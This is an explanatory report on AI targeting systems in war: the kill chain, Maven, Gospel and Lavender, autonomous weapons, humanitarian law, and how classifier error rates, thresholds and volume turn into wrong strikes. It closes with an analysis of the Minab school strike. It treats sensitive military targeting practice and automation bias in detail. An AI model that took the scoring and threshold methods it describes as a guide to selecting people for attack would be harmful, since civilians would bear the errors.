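# Whether AI could become a direct cause of war, war crimes or large disasters

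## What would it mean for a machine to cause a war or an atrocity without intending it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for targets, rank them and draft options for commanders. Some weapons now also choose what they hit. According to one argument, AI could cause a war, an atrocity or a large disaster without intending to if it made a mistake, or carried out a badly chosen instruction exactly, and people acted on the result because they trusted it or had no time to check it. The software would not need aims of its own, or to turn against its makers as it tends to in popular fears.

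The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of these projects, which do work such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which at least shows that those teams had looked for risks. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects are at an early stage.

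### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from gathering intelligence to striking a target and assessing the result. Armies divide it up in different ways. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer that the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, splits it into six stages and illustrates them with a fictional attack. Airwars says the kinds of software in the example are already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

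The first stage is sensing. Satellites, phones and cameras produce more data than analysts can read, so the army in the story uses software to compare satellite images and flag anything unusual. Analysts would once have decided where to look. In a month the software flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The next stage is surveillance. The army logs every phone that enters the area around the building. When one of the phones sends a text, a program intercepts it and produces a translation containing the words "launching soon". Nobody checks the translation, because the analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away.

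At the third stage, identification, software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo. Another program has used call records, social media and facial recognition to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force. Christo scores seven, and the army's system counts anyone at seven or above as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject that rating, runs short of time, skips part of the evidence and confirms it. At the next stage, selection, a drone's image-recognition software labels four figures loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

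Real armies have software for this stage too. In the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders could use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporates Anthropic's AI model Claude, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The fifth stage is the strike, and how much an army delegates there depends heavily on the weapon. An operator may steer a munition all the way to its target. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that can guide themselves to a target once the operator has picked it and given the order. Other weapons also pick the target. The last stage is assessment, when somebody has to establish what the strike hit. The Arms Control Association notes that Maven can review damage reports after an attack. A wrong entry at this stage can mislead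 whoever plans the next attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict, says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that when several systems contribute to one decision, a fault in one can cascade through the whole process. This happens in Christo's case without any single gross error. A doubtful translation triggers an emergency procedure, which cuts the review to three minutes, too little time for anyone to examine the score properly. Airwars wrote the story to illustrate this mechanism, so it is not evidence of how often it occurs.

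### Two kinds of system, and the person in the loop

Most of the software in that story is AI decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, while a person makes the formal decision. Israel's Lavender is a real example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a database that scores people on their phone contacts, social media connections and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack.

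Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that this person does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger it. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s.

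Military writers describe the operator's place with the image of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the phrases to the Pentagon's own categories:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and engage by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it.
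- With a human *out of* the loop, it selects and engages with no further intervention.

These phrases have no agreed legal force, and one machine can fall under more than one of them. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission alone. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. A change of orders could therefore move such a drone from one category to another without any change to the hardware. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a person in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over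 the use of force" but does not specify what is appropriate.

A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify such cases. Operators directed the drone to the station, and its onboard software then appears to have picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and outside specialists inferred this from the wreckage, according to an Outlook India report based on the *New York Times*. Russia has not confirmed it.

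Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* and calls the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", since a hurried person who approves whatever the software recommends adds little. Wood and colleagues would keep the two apart because, in their view, a decision-support system can distort its users' judgment, whereas the problems of an autonomous weapon with tightly limited tasks are mostly about reliability. Evidence that analysts defer to a scoring program is therefore of little use in assessing a missile that homes in on radars.

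### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, covers attacks with either kind of system. Three of its rules matter most, and the ICRC sets out each of them:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also off limits.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack that they should expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
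- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

All of them call for judgment about a particular place at a particular time. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon set to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A submarine's sonar signature is much harder to confuse with anything civilian. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgments in advance, for every strike it might carry out. The user of a decision-support system can make them at the time, but partly on evidence the software has selected.

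A war crime is a serious violation of these rules, or of others in the same body of law, for which a court can punish an individual. The ICRC's *Definition of War Crimes* includes directing attacks at civilians and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. International courts have held that the offender must act wilfully, which includes acting recklessly as well as intentionally. A person acts recklessly by going ahead while aware of a substantial risk of causing unlawful harm. The exact mental state required varies by crime.

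A strike that kills many civilians through an honest mistake may not be a war crime, while a deliberate attack on civilians can be one even if the weapon fails and nobody is hurt. Software has no state of mind that a court could examine, so under current law an AI cannot literally commit a war crime. At most, a person could commit one by relying recklessly on the software, or the software could contribute to a killing that would have been a crime if anyone had intended it.

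### Three senses of "cause"

Suppose a railway signal shows green when it should show red, and a train runs into the one ahead. If the driver would have braked at a red light, the crash would not have happened without the faulty signal. Lawyers call the faulty signal a "but-for" cause of the crash. This is a broad category, which also includes the decision to build the railway.

If the driver was also speeding on wet rails, the train might not have stopped in time even with a working signal. The signal fault is then a contributing factor, one of several things that made the crash more likely or worse.

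In the final case, the train drives itself, and the false green signal keeps it from braking. The fault is a direct cause of the crash because no free human decision comes between them. Someone did decide to run driverless trains, but they did so before the fault occurred.

A decision-support system can easily be a cause in the first two senses. Whether it can be a cause in the third sense depends on whether the commander who approved the strike was really free to refuse. Khlaaf's point about hurried approval implies that this freedom can exist in name only.

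Autonomous weapons seem similar to the driverless train. The ICRC still insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and it dates each attack from the moment of activation. This explains well who must obey the law, but the third sense of "cause" depends on whether a human decision comes after the sensor's mistake, and the ICRC's account does not place one there.

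### The argument, and where people dispute it

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces hand over to software decisions, or parts of decisions, about whom to attack or how to read an enemy's moves.
2. The software sometimes errs, or it faithfully pursues an objective that its designers specified badly.
3. People, or other machines, act on the output without catching the fault.
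4. Grave harm follows, although nothing in the machine wanted it.

American officials reject the first step, at least as critics usually put it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* sets this remark against the lack of any explicit legal limit on where in the kill chain AI may be used. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that US commanders also distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Hegseth's statement could be entirely accurate without refuting the first step, because that step concerns parts of decisions. In the Airwars story, a person approved the strike, relying on a translation, a score and a set of image labels that software had supplied.

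Hardly anyone denies that the software makes mistakes. They are hard to avoid in war because enemies deceive and change their behaviour, and data from before the fighting soon goes out of date. A badly specified objective is a different problem. The rule that counts anyone with a score of seven out of ten as a member of the enemy force could run exactly as designed and still put civilians on a target list.

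It is still disputed whether people do better without the software. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting functions can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to bystanders. The ICRC also accepts that careful use of decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm. If so, the second step remains true, but a system could cause an atrocity and still reduce civilian deaths overall. Khlaaf puts the accuracy and reliability of such systems at 30 to 60 per cent, but she names no system or test for that figure, so it cannot settle the dispute.

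The third step depends on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which the ICRC considers especially strong under the pressures of combat. People do catch some errors. Khlaaf herself cites an Israeli case in which translation software confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list until someone noticed. Finding out how often people catch such errors requires experiments and case records.

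The fourth step is easier to fill in for an atrocity than for a war, because a single strike can be an atrocity. Members of Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An unintended war requires one government to misread a warning or an incident and act on it, and the other to respond in kind. The ICRC is concerned that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and of escalation, meaning an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, whether intended or not.

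Khlaaf agrees that nothing in the machine wanted the harm, and for her this is a reason to distrust talk of machines as causes. She argues that such talk helps to "launder accountability", and that the blame belongs to the people who design these systems and to those who deploy them despite knowing how unreliable they are. Some philosophers doubt that there is always someone to blame, and use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where there isn't.

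## How do AI targeting systems turn errors into strikes?

Most public knowledge of AI targeting concerns the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. All three are decision-support systems, so a software error leads to a strike only when people act on it. The number of errors that lead to strikes depends on the software's accuracy, how rare real targets are, and how many targets the staff process in a day.

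### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir replaced it. The project produced a platform that is essentially a shared digital map, which the Washington think tank CSIS describes in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

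Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. The operator selects a box, and another program proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target. The operator compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

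Language models, which came later, let staff ask about the battlefield in ordinary English and get suggested courses of action. They speed up the steps between a detection and a decision. They do not find the targets, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

Public Pentagon demonstrations and statements by named officials document this workflow well, although CSIS also relies on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven's role in the war with Iran took longer to confirm. Central Command would say only that it was using a variety of AI tools, and in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the link to Maven came from her own reporting. Domani's *L'Ia va in guerra con il marchio Palantir* reports that Stanley publicly acknowledged Maven's role in May 2026 and said 13,000 targets had been hit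 in 38 days. The claim that language models made targeting five times faster is less well supported because it comes from one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, the system recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures of about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since then but gives no accuracy rate. Military Times was still quoting the 2024 figures during the war with Iran.

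The 60 per cent figure reflects missed targets as well as false identifications, so it does not mean that 40 per cent of strikes hit the wrong thing. Overlooking a tank lowers the program's score but does not put a civilian on a target list. Estimating wrong strikes would require knowing how often a yellow box surrounds something harmless, and the published figures do not separate those cases from the misses.

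### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people, according to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. According to IDF (2024), an online account by the Israel Defense Forces last updated in October 2026, Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. The account says the analyst must independently examine the grounds for the suggestion, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike it. It describes Lavender as a database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups.

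A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. They described Gospel as a set of hundreds of predictive algorithms that analyze intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. Three of the people interviewed said that Lavender scores how likely someone is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

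The two versions contradict each other here. The IDF told the *Guardian* that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and a score of this kind is such a prediction. The insiders' account is more specific and comes from several people, but all of them were anonymous.

Gospel's output is much less disputed. The military announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year there, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

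### The dispute over Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham first made Lavender public in April 2024, in an investigation of the same name published by +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Four of the six gave that number, according to the *Guardian*'s report on the same testimony, carried by Ednews.

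The sources also said that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. Ynet reports that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. One officer, quoted in an excerpt on Longreads (2024), said that people normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

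The sources said commanders had approved in advance how many civilians a strike could kill for some categories of target. The *Post* investigation put the limit at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, citing soldiers' testimony to the Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence, and noted that the *New York Times* had reported 20. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

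The IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. It says that nobody may attack a person solely because they appear in the database, and that officers must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually rather than by category. A military spokesman said in 2024 that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members would amount to a list of potential targets.

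Much of the military's denial concerns what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources described what officers did, so both could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military also does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

Later reporting casts doubt on the 20-second figure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early accounts of review within seconds "likely incorrect", citing the *Post* investigation. People interviewed for that investigation said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war.

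But the same investigation supports other parts of the first reports. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. So the 20-second figure probably doesn't describe the normal procedure, but two separate sets of interviews provide evidence that some units hardly checked. Neither set shows how many strikes this affected.

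### Where the errors come from

A target record can be right when someone enters it and wrong by the time of the attack. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that outdated data contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, and that officials also blamed over-reliance on Palantir's software. Records about people also become outdated, and some Israeli soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people Lavender flagged were still active in Hamas. Analysts had to update Israel's older target bank continuously to guard against this, which was slow work.

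Mislabelled data causes errors earlier, when the program learns from examples. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the project. Lavender's examples were people, and Fortune (2024) relays a claim by unnamed sources that they included civil defence workers. If that is true, the program learned to treat these workers' habits as signs of a fighter. A test that used the same labels would have counted the resulting mistakes as correct.

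Sensors add noise to the data that targeting systems use. Maven's first algorithms, which the project team sent to Somalia, judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes marking objects flickered on and off as the algorithms detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. They also flagged everything, Manson told Hendrix, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After some adjustment, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Weather remained a problem for years. Military Times reports that, in the Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

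No sensor, however good, can observe whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the software has to use proxies, which are measurable traits that tend to go with membership. A fighter avoiding surveillance changes phones and addresses often, but so does a family that keeps fleeing the bombing. A militant's cousin may be in the same WhatsApp group as him.

Proxies can also distort estimates of how many civilians a strike will kill. One soldier told the *Post* about a program used for a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The calculation left out people whose phones were switched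 off and children who had none. The building might still be a military target, but the commander would judge proportionality using a count that was too low.

That 25 per cent is a threshold, as is the score of seven that marked Christo as an enemy fighter in the Airwars story. A scoring program only ranks people, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also flags more civilians, so there is no technically correct answer, and the choice depends on how many wrong names commanders will accept. Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

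Programs also do worse in conditions unlike those in their training data. Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its algorithms did poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Bateman and Manson recount that American staff gathered new satellite pictures and had the algorithms retrained overnight, so people can often fix this kind of error once they notice it.

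A targeting system's confidence rating may not help people notice its errors. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence rating was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data.

Finally, enemies try to fool targeting systems. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Camouflage mainly makes systems miss targets, but deception that imitates ordinary life is more dangerous for civilians because it makes them harder to tell from fighters. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israel's software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. The IDF says it needs these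 tools partly because Hamas hides among civilians, but that also makes the tools less reliable.

These errors can be hard to trace later. An Israeli analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was.

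### How a good classifier produces a bad list

Software that is rarely wrong about any one person can still produce a list with many wrong names on it. In an invented example, 3 per cent of 1,000,000 people are fighters, and a program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
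| Everyone else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The list has 36,700 names, and 9,700 of them, about 26 per cent, belong to non-fighters. The program wrongly lists only one non-fighter in a hundred, but there are 32 non-fighters for every fighter, so these errors make up a large share of the list. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate. If it were lower and the program's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the names would be wrong.

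A base rate of 3 per cent is realistic. Israeli military intelligence has a database of 47,653 Palestinians in Gaza whom it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. That is about 2 per cent of a population of some 2.2 million. At a base rate of 2 per cent, with the rest of the example unchanged, 35 per cent of the flagged names would be wrong.

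Suppose that commanders lower the threshold to get a longer list, so that the program finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. In the original population of a million, this adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people to the list. Slightly more than half of the people on the list are then not fighters.

The example also shows why "90 per cent accurate" means little without a definition. It could mean that the program finds 90 per cent of fighters, but that figure does not measure how many civilians it flags. It could mean that the program wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilians, but in Gaza that would be more than 200,000 people, far more than the 37,000 whom Lavender reportedly marked. The most natural reading of Ynet's description is that the unit checked a sample of names on the list and found nine in ten correct. If so, and if the sample was representative,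 about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The true number could be higher if the checkers used the same loose definition of a Hamas operative that was reportedly used in the training data.

### What volume does

A wrong name on a list does no harm if a reviewer removes it. A simple formula puts the steps together:

wrong strikes = targets × error rate × share of errors missed in review

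In another invented example, staff process 1,000 targets with an error rate of 2 per cent, and reviewers miss half of the errors, which results in 10 wrong strikes. Better software then halves the error rate to 1 per cent and lets the same staff process 4,000 targets. If reviewers still miss half of the errors, the number of wrong strikes doubles to 20, even though each strike is half as likely to be wrong.

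Reviewers might not keep up that standard, because they have less time for each target and may come to trust the software too much. If they missed 80 per cent of the errors, the total would be 32.

Real increases in volume are larger than in this example. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. With ten times as many strikes, the military would have to cut either the error rate or the share of errors that reviewers miss by 90 per cent to keep the number of wrong strikes constant. Manson cautions that AI may not account for the whole increase, because planners choose some targets long before a war.

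Maven could support an even faster pace. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in March 2026 that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Manson puts its capacity at 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from about 1,000 without them, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages roughly 340 a day, so the campaign as a whole ran well below that capacity.

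In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Scrutiny probably fell less sharply than staffing. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, has said that before such tools people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If that held for the Iraq cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people could then give each target at most a third of the attention it used to get. This is a rough estimate from two loosely related figures, but it suggests that the software removed a great deal of drudgery and some of the checking.

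*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Mother Jones reports that Israeli forces used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. If AI detected 200,000 targets and 1 per cent were wrong, people would have had 2,000 errors to catch.

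Supporters of these systems reply that speed can save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The formula cannot show whether he is right, because it counts wrong strikes but not the length of the war or the civilians killed in strikes on genuine targets.

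A system's accuracy rate is also only an average. Human analysts working separately tend to make different mistakes, but a wrong label or a badly chosen proxy in one program affects every person who fits the pattern. If Lavender did learn to mistake rescue workers for fighters, it would have repeated the error across Gaza, wherever rescue workers used their phones in the same way.

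## Did AI cause the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A database record still classed the school building as part of a naval base, an error people had made years before anyone entered the target into the Maven targeting system. The dispute is about whether Maven, and the way staff used it, contributed to the failure to catch the error before the strike.

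### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances and blue and pink walls. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, reports that the dividing walls were completed in 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

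In 2019 an American intelligence analyst logged the changes in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the record.

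In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, partly because they had to assess how each target served the aims of the operation. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

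Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school during morning lessons. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved (quoted in YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). The mission concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base and missed.

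Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175. Early reports gave the higher figures. Lawfare reported at least 175, and Military Times attributed a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. Later counts are lower and closer together. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026) reports that the news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, also gives 156. Drop Site's figures for children and teachers match the prosecutor's, so it may not have made a separate count. The death toll was probably about 156 or 157.

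### What officials say the Pentagon found

President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. By early March, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was probably responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the evidence "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

A full investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. Its findings reached Central Command in April, but officials then wanted to look further into mistakes going back years, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school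 strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release. The Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike by 22 November, after the elections, according to a summary of reporting by *The Atlantic* in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

For now, the best evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Those who talked to the Los Angeles Times said that small failures had added up. One was that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

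Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do, which can differ from what the contract says.

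Palantir and the officials could both be right, because Maven may have worked as specified while its users assumed that it did more. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some. So such a check was technically possible, although nobody has shown that it would have flagged the Minab record.

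Another failure, unrelated to software, was that no one on Central Command's civilian harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Officials attributed the lack of a review both to staff cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning. The Biden administration had built up teams to anticipate and reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, cutting staff across several of them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

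CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. They said senior officers ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, the false record survived partly because superiors chose to go ahead after people had raised the general problem, and not only because staff thought the software was checking it.

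Press reports briefly gave a different explanation. In September, Reuters reported that, according to the UN mission, the United States had acted on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* carries this version. If it were true, planners would have been pursuing a particular man on fresh information, and the age of the database would have mattered much less. Reuters then withdrew the claim, and its corrected story, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to the school's proximity to the IRGC naval complex. The mission's own words, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, concern a failure to update the school's entry in American targeting databases, which the mission considered reckless. This matches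 what the Pentagon officials described, so there is no good reason to include the commander in an explanation of the strike.

### The case for blaming people and not AI

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said AI was not to blame. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Human analysts had missed the new walls in the satellite pictures and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it.

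Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Human reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they ask for such a comparison only if they notice something odd. A reviewer without an older image would have had little reason to doubt the record.

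Albergotti's account of where the error came from has held up well, since every later report also traces the error to old data. The account is weaker on why nobody caught the error. Albergotti's sources were mostly describing how the military usually handles such a target, and they spoke when the full investigation had barely begun. The officials who later blamed over-reliance on Maven had worked on that investigation.

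Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, holds a view that fits both accounts. He told Albergotti that there was a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs", and he has also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Just Security suggests how both accounts could be true. If Maven took in the old classification without verifying it, the software did not create the error but may have lent it "a false aura of analytical confidence". The claim that the error was already there is now fairly well supported, since officials say the site entered Maven with its classification uncorrected. The only evidence that Maven made staff more confident in the classification is the officials' remark about what some staff expected.

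### What would have prevented it?

One way to sort out these causes is to imagine changing one at a time and ask whether the missiles would still have hit the school.

With accurate data, there would almost certainly have been no direct hit on the school and far fewer deaths. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the list. The children would still have been in danger, because the base was less than 100 yards away and would have remained a lawful target. But at a preschool near enough for its windows to shatter and concrete to fall, a teacher was able to lead her pupils out.

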